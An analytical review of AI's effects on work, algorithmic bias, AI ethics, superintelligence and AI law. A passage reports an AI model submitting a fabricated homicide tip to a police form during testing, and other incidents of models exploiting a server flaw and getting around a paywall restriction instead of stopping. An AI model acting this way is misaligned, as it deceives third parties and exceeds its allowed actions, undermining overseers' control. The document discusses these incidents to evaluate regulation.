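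AI may be affecting young workers first. In *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*, Klein Teeselink told Singh that his study of British firms had found hiring in exposed jobs slowing especially for younger and more junior people, and that a similar American study had found the same. Boyd thought totals would hide this sort of effect. But DEWR found that Australians aged 20 to 24 had done slightly better than older workers since ChatGPT's release, and the reviewer in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* considers claims of harm to particular groups premature.

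US job figures for November 2026 are hard to interpret. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that unemployment fell to 4.0% although the economy lost 6,000 jobs, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. The rate fell partly because the labour force shrank by about 178,000 people. A single month also means little, because the monthly change in jobs that year ranged from a gain of 214,000 to a loss of 156,000, according to Brown (2026) in *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) connects the weak hiring with interest rates and inflation. Rainey credits investment in AI with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs.

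Counts of layoffs attributed to AI are weaker evidence because they depend on the reasons companies choose to give. Executives may find it more flattering to blame AI than to admit they hired too many people, or they may prefer not to mention AI at all. Amazon cut more than 30,000 jobs between October 2025 and January 2026 while investing heavily in AI, but said it was reducing bureaucracy. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers at the Yale Budget Lab found some support for explanations like Amazon's and called anxiety about AI's effect on the current labour market "largely speculative".

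This evidence is a weak guide to the effects of more capable systems. In the insurance example, growth saved jobs only because people still did four of the ten tasks. If software could do all ten, and any new ones, insurers would handle additional claims with more software instead of hiring people. In a lecture at Gresham College, Susskind (2026) distinguished frictional technological unemployment, where work exists but people lack the skills for it or live in the wrong place, from structural technological unemployment, where there is not enough work for people to do. The 2026 data provide some evidence against a large wave of either kind so far, but they cannot rule out structural unemployment in future because they record the effects of earlier systems in the firms that had adopted them.

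In 2013 Frey and Osborne listed creativity and social skill among the obstacles to automation. They thought jobs requiring much of either would probably be safe for a decade or two, and noted that no program could yet pass for human in typed conversation. Language models could do so within about ten years. Frey and Osborne had underestimated what machines would do with words, even though the public reading of their 47% figure was far too gloomy about jobs.

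DEWR quotes forecasts that still differ widely. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to heavily affect only 5% of jobs over ten years, while Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has said unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within one to five years. It would be a useful early sign if DEWR's 2% effect grew and also appeared with the other measures of exposure.

### Bias in data-driven systems

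Frey and Osborne expected computers to take over many tasks that need subtle judgement, partly because they assumed an algorithm's decisions are "unbiased". Weber and Prietl reject that assumption in their handbook chapter. No chapter has "inequality" in its title, but theirs deals most directly with one of the sources of inequality.

Weber and Prietl distinguish three approaches that have dominated AI in turn: symbolic AI, which includes rule-based expert systems; connectionist AI, which uses networks of simple units loosely modelled on brain cells; and data-driven AI, which depends on very large datasets. They argue that each approach carries assumptions about what knowledge is and what the world consists of, and that its users rarely state these assumptions. They cite racist risk assessment tools in US criminal justice, sexist recruiting tools and highly stereotypical digital assistants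 as evidence that the results are far from neutral.

In the data-driven case, the assumption is roughly that past records are a good guide to how to treat the next person. A court may want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but nobody has a record of all crimes, only of arrests. If police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, Black residents will be arrested more often for the same conduct, and a program trained on arrests will rate them as more dangerous. Deleting race from the data does not fix this, because addresses and earlier arrests carry much of the same information.

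Hiring tools go wrong in a similar way when they learn from a company's past choices. In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had given up an experimental recruiting program that marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The program had learned mostly from men's CVs.

Elliott makes a milder version of the point in his introduction, writing that a language system is only as good as its data and can make existing bias worse without proper training and ethical assessment. He thus treats bias as a fault in the data, whereas Weber and Prietl find it in the approach itself. They want their analysis to help make different kinds of AI possible.

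Three chapters in Part II cover fields where inequality and bias matter. Jo Bates writes about big data, which AI systems depend on. Louis Everuss writes about smart borders, where people wrongly flagged by a system are often foreigners, with fewer ways to complain than a citizen who is refused a loan. Eric Hsu writes about robotic care for older people, which could create a more obvious inequality if poorer care homes end up with robots while richer ones keep their nurses.

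Engineers have a good answer to much of this criticism because they can measure bias and reduce it. They can feed a hiring program 10,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, count how often the scores differ, adjust the program and run the test again. Nobody can do that with a manager, so a biased program may be easier to correct than a biased person. People know about some of the tools that Weber and Prietl mention only because somebody tested them.

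But an engineer first has to decide what to measure, and reasonable measures can conflict. The best-known dispute concerned COMPAS, a risk score that some US courts use. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the score had wrongly rated Black people as higher-risk about twice as often as white people. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both could be right, as these invented figures show:

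| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 100 | 100 |
| Arrested again | 50 | 20 |
| Rated high-risk | 50 | 20 |
| Rated high-risk and arrested again | 40 | 16 |
| Rated high-risk but not arrested again | 10 | 4 |

In both groups, 80% of the people rated high-risk were arrested again, and 80% of the people arrested again had been rated high-risk. The tool is fair by these two measures. But of the 50 people in group A who were not arrested again, it wrongly flagged 10, or 20%. In group B it wrongly flagged 4 out of 80, or 5%. As long as the groups have different arrest rates and the tool makes mistakes, no adjustment can make all three measures equal across the groups. Somebody has to choose among them, and that choice is a matter of justice, not engineering. Müller's chapter likewise treats bias as a question of ethics. The table also can't show whether group A committed more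 crimes or was just policed more heavily.

Kelan (2026), in *Patterns of Inclusion*, a book on gender and the future of work, examines how algorithmic bias comes to look "ultimately fixable". Often it is fixable, at least in part, and a company that has not run the CV test has no excuse. But describing bias this way risks making the withdrawal of a tool look like a failure of effort. Amazon's engineers edited their recruiting program to ignore the particular words they had caught, but they could not be sure it would not screen out women in other ways, and the company eventually dropped it.

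## Ethics, law and the control of advanced AI

### What counts as an ethical problem

Müller (2021) begins *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* by limiting the chapter to problems where people do not readily know the right thing to do. This excludes using AI to steal, which is clearly wrong, and technical questions about how to reach an outcome that everyone wants. Whether an army may ever let a machine kill could qualify, because it may be hard to decide. Müller also distances himself from "ethics washing", in which companies and governments use the word "ethical" much as they use "green", to look good without changing what they do.

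This approach leads Müller to play down some popular worries. He doubts that a driverless car will ever have to choose whom to hit, a question many writers take from the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. He is similarly unconcerned that robots will dehumanize care, because most care robots, existing or foreseeable, lift patients and carry things.

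The test unhelpfully excludes wrongs that everyone recognises and nobody stops, but Müller does not apply it strictly. He calls the surveillance economy a scandal, which treats the matter as settled, and he discusses biased recruiting software although few people would defend it. This flexibility suits a social science handbook, whose readers will often want to know why an obvious wrong persists.

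For most of the chapter, Müller treats AI systems as objects of ethics, meaning tools that people make and use. In the last part, he asks whether they could also be subjects, with duties or rights of their own. He distinguishes moral agents, who have responsibilities, from moral patients, who have rights because harm to them matters. An animal that feels pain but cannot justify its choices is a patient but not an agent. Müller is sceptical of "machine ethics". Its weak versions stretch the idea of "having an ethics" to include something like a safe autopilot, and its strong versions describe machines that may not exist yet.

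Müller comes closest to the sociologists on opacity. When a program refuses someone a credit card or gives a donor organ to another patient, the person affected often cannot find out why. He describes such systems as part of a "power structure". With machine learning, even the programmers may not know which patterns the system used, which makes bias harder to find. He mentions the objection that people demand better explanations from machines than from one another. The objection is fair, but it does not resolve the problem of power, because a bank could understand its model perfectly and still refuse to explain its decision to the applicant.

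Müller has since revised the longer entry on which he based the chapter, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He now treats opacity as a problem of knowledge and mentions power only briefly, in a later passage on autonomy. He also distinguishes the causes that led to a decision from the reasons a rational agent would give for it. This is helpful because someone refused bail wants reasons, even if a list of causes may satisfy an engineer.

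### Superintelligence

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the basic argument about superintelligence in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual tasks would design better machines than people can, and those machines could design even better ones. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Writers now call this turning point the singularity.

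The inventor Ray Kurzweil added dates by projecting the growth of computing power, which had doubled about every two years since 1970. He expected supercomputers to match the brain's capacity by 2010, people to be able to upload their minds by 2030, and the singularity by 2045. Müller considers processing power a poor measure of intelligence, but he agrees that people underestimate exponential growth. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he gives the example of someone taking 30 steps, the first one metre long and each later step twice as long as the one before. He says this person would reach the Moon, but the steps add up to about 1.07 million kilometres, nearly three times that distance.

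The argument that a superintelligent machine would be dangerous also assumes that intelligence does not bring benevolence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) made the risk widely known, defends this assumption with his orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Philosophers in the tradition of Kant have held instead that a more rational being would understand morality better and be better able to act on it. If Bostrom is right, a highly intelligent machine might wipe people out simply because its goal gave no weight to their survival.

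Müller collects several criticisms:

- Kurzweil and Bostrom seem to treat intelligence as a single scale on which one can rank every agent, yet neither discusses at length what it is.
- Actual AI research may not be heading towards a singularity, in which case the worry is about a fictional technology and comes from human fears.
- Talk of all-knowing beings, a last day and immortality sounds religious, and it is unclear how anyone could know what an omniscient being would do.

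The first criticism is weaker than it looks, because the danger does not depend on a single scale. A machine would only have to beat people at skills that bring power, such as planning, persuasion, engineering and hacking. The religious undertones may explain why some people like the story, but they are not evidence for or against it. The serious question left is the direction of research. Müller still called it open in early 2026, though he also wrote that most predictions about AI's impact in the previous five years had been too low.

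He concludes only that the discussion is justified, because the stakes are so high and even someone who finds the singularity very unlikely could be wrong. With about 8 billion people alive, a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction amounts to 8 million deaths on average. This is a good argument for discussing the risk and funding research on it, but it doesn't show how much anyone should give up to reduce it.

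The revised entry is more detailed here. Müller explains "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so even a machine built to make paperclips would have a reason to seize them. He has argued with Michael Cannon that the case for extinction risk relies on two incompatible notions of intelligence, one that includes moral thinking and one that does not. A defender could reply that the narrower kind is dangerous enough, since a machine might understand morality and still not act on it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Müller also discusses "fanaticism", the view that a tiny chance of an enormous outcome outweighs moderate benefits that are nearly certain. He thinks being too cautious has drawbacks, as does being too bold. He also cites philosophers who point out that people who dismiss the risk also rely on speculative stories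 about how humanity survives.

### The control problem and value alignment

In Müller's narrow sense, the control problem is how people can remain in control of an AI system once it is superintelligent. In his wide sense, it is how to make sure that an AI system turns out to be positive as humans perceive it, which is sometimes called value alignment. Solving one problem does not necessarily solve the other. A dictator might have perfect control over a system that makes everyone else miserable, and a system might treat people well even though nobody could switch it off.

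The difficulty of staying in control of an AI system depends heavily on the speed of take-off, which is how quickly the system goes from human level to superintelligence. If this took decades, people could notice mistakes and correct them, but they could do very little if it took a weekend. Müller illustrates an older difficulty with value alignment through King Midas, who got his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat.

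By 2026 Müller was putting more weight on alignment. He writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that humans would find it very difficult to control a superintelligent system already in use, so most of the discussion is about giving it suitable values at the design stage. If those values remain stable, people do not need to control the system further, but any mistake in the values would persist too. By Müller's own test, only part of this is ethics, namely which values such a system should have and who should choose them, because people do not know the answers. Building the chosen values into a machine is a technical problem, and he now describes technical AI safety as a closely related but separate task.

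### Four models of law

In *Models of Law and Regulation for AI*, the working paper for their handbook chapter, Petit and De Cooman (2020) sort legal thinking about AI into four models, find a failing in each, and propose a fifth. The abstract of the printed chapter, which has the same title (Petit and De Cooman, 2021), includes the same four models and the same proposal.

| Model | What lawyers ask | Example | Failing |
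|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law ("black letter") | How do current rules apply to AI? | Whether a song written by AI can have copyright | Irrelevance |
| New branches of law ("emergent") | Does AI need rules of its own? | A law of drones or of driverless cars | Redundancy |
| Ethics | Which principles should makers follow? | The EU's 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI | Good intentions that change little |
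| Risk regulation | Which rules would prevent harm? | A German commission's scale of five risk levels | Knee-jerk rules |

Existing law can address the wrong problems because lawyers need cases to reason about and often take them from science fiction. Most science fiction written before 2000 showed people travelling in hover cars by about 2020, so legislators who believed it would have written detailed but useless laws on flying cars. Petit and De Cooman also see a gap in existing laws, which cover how people treat machines but hardly address how machines treat people.

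The American judge Frank Easterbrook mocked the habit of inventing a legal field for each new thing as "the law of the horse". If a robot gardener causes damage while mowing the lawn, ordinary liability rules are enough. Petit and De Cooman think the same holds for AI in general because AI imitates people, so a law for AI would mostly copy the law for people. Their reasoning fits the gardener, but it applies much less to things that no person can do, such as recognising every face in a city at once.

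Petit and De Cooman argue that ethics fails for three reasons. Companies use voluntary principles to hold off binding laws, people disagree about what is right, and firms can move their research to countries with low standards. As evidence of disagreement, they cite the Moral Machine, an online MIT experiment in which people in 233 countries and territories made 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare. The answers fell into a Western, an Eastern and a Southern cluster. This is good evidence that people disagree. Petit and De Cooman suggest that no answer is therefore better or worse than another, which does not follow. They also rely on trolley problems, which Müller, five chapters earlier, considers irrelevant to real cars.

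They cite the response to the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster as an example of knee-jerk regulation, because some countries with little risk of earthquakes gave up nuclear power and turned to fossil fuels. They fear that one crash by an AI autopilot could similarly lead to a ban, even if automated flights were safer. Their objection applies more to panicking politicians than to risk regulation, which is supposed to rest on evidence.

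### The fifth model

Petit and De Cooman propose matching the law to the type of externality that an AI system produces. An externality is normally a cost or benefit of an activity to people who are not party to it. Petit and De Cooman define it more loosely. They count everyone except the AI system as a third party, so the death of a worker killed by his employer's robot is an externality.

An externality is discrete if it is personal, random, rare or endurable, as when a robot gardener mistakes the neighbour's cat for a pest and sprays it with poison. Courts should deal with these cases afterwards under existing law. An externality is systemic if it is local (affecting a sizeable part of the population), predictable, frequent or unsustainable, as when AI erodes privacy across a society. For these, legislators should consider new rules but test them first, as Japan did by letting robot makers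 try their machines on public roads in special zones.

The last type is what Petit and De Cooman call an "existernality", an externality so large that it could end or transform humanity. It must be global, improbable, unpredictable and terminal. In such cases governments may act before anything has happened, or even before anyone has built the technology. Petit and De Cooman would start with international or regional bodies and give experts a large say.

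They defend such early action by comparing two mistakes. If governments fail to stop a real existential threat, humanity is gone and cannot correct the error. If governments act against a threat that was never real, something is lost, but people survive. In their view, the first mistake is so much worse that it "excuses any and every" instance of the second.

This argument goes too far because it gives no weight to how likely the threat is. Suppose that banning some medical AI would cause a million deaths and remove a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction. With 8 billion people alive, the ban would save eight lives on average (more if one counts future generations), yet the argument would still excuse it. It also conflicts with their own warning about knee-jerk rules, where they call preparing for "black swans", rare and extreme events that nobody sees coming, a waste of time and resources.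 They later describe existernalities as black swans. The argument is much better when the probability is substantial, but their definition excludes such cases.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

A small incident from 2026 looks like an easy case for the fifth model. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the site gave no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited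 filling in forms. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records, and no investigator received it.

This was a discrete externality by Petit and De Cooman's definitions because it was random and probably rare, and everyone could endure it. They would therefore leave it to the courts. But a court can act only when somebody sues, and the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them more than eleven weeks later. Even then, damage from a message that went to spam would be hard to prove. Courts may do better when the harm is larger. In November, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #86* new lawsuits against AI companies over loss of control.

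The tip also looks less discrete alongside the other cases Anthropic disclosed. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four categories, which include running commands on a server through a software flaw and getting around a restriction to reach data behind a fee. The company judged the real-world impact minimal. It attributed most of the behaviour to "persistence", in which a model that cannot complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping. Such a tendency is predictable once noticed, and it is present wherever the model is used. The tip is therefore a single event with a systemic tendency behind it, and the fifth model gives no rule for whether to treat it as discrete or systemic. A duty to report such incidents quickly would have helped the police more than the right to sue.

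### Extinction risk

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over concerns that AI could cause human extinction (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*). Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the company and stayed, publicly agreed with Coxon's concerns. He put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10% (Ali, 2026). Hubinger considered current risks low, and his estimate was about a future without proper safeguards (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*).

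Extinction is the clearest example of what Petit and De Cooman call an existernality, but their definition covers only improbable harms, and a 10% risk is not improbable. As the estimate rises from one in a million to one in ten, extinction leaves the class in which governments may act at once. The nearest remaining class is the systemic one, where governments are supposed to run trials first, so the scheme wrongly slows the response as extinction becomes more likely.

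The definition would be better if it dropped "improbable" and "unpredictable" and kept "global" and "terminal". Petit and De Cooman partly accept this in a footnote, where they concede that an imminent existernality is not unpredictable. They explain "improbable" as what "rational wisdom" usually dismisses as fictional, so perhaps they meant a threat's reputation rather than its probability. That reading avoids the earlier problem, but a threat would then stop qualifying as soon as respectable people took it seriously. By November 2026, more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, had signed a public statement about the severe risks of Anthropic's work.

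Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, and there are no past extinctions by AI from which to calculate a better one. Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, reports that security experts want tighter oversight, not panic, because of the incidents already on record. But legislators don't have to settle on 10% to justify expensive precautions, because even a 1% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 80 million of the people now alive.

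### The laws since 2021

Later law mostly follows the fourth model, risk regulation. The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets strict conditions for high-risk ones, such as hiring. It leaves most other systems alone or requires only that people know they are dealing with AI. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, and the developers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce "systemic risks". The preamble mentions problems of control among these risks. On social scoring, the legislators went further than the EU's expert group, which had failed to agree on red lines for citizen scoring, as Petit and De Cooman noted in 2020.

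California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, for instance because a model evades its developer's control. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents. Both laws cover only advanced AI, so they also belong to the second model. The charge of redundancy does not really apply to them, since no older law made developers explain how they would keep a model under control. The Philadelphia tip would probably not have counted as a critical incident in California, because it hurt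 nobody.

None of these laws follows the fifth model. The EU's outright bans cover familiar wrongs that are neither improbable nor terminal. For the gravest risks, all three laws mainly require developers to assess, document and report. Müller warned in his chapter that regulation might remain "toothless" against economic and political power. This is a reasonable worry about laws that let developers write their own safety plans, but too harsh a description of the AI Act, which carries large fines.

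The AI Act does not apply to purely military systems, such as the lethal autonomous weapons in Sauer's chapter. Petit and De Cooman list a permanent state of war brought on by such weapons as an existernality, although the weapons are hardly unpredictable, since governments have discussed them at the United Nations for years. Müller is less alarmed and thinks autonomous weapons might make wars less bad if they reduced war crimes. He worries more about criminals and other non-state groups using them. By 2026 he thought a total ban was no longer likely. He writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that humans are officially still always "in the loop", but that they contribute less when AI identifies the targets, especially when speed is crucial.
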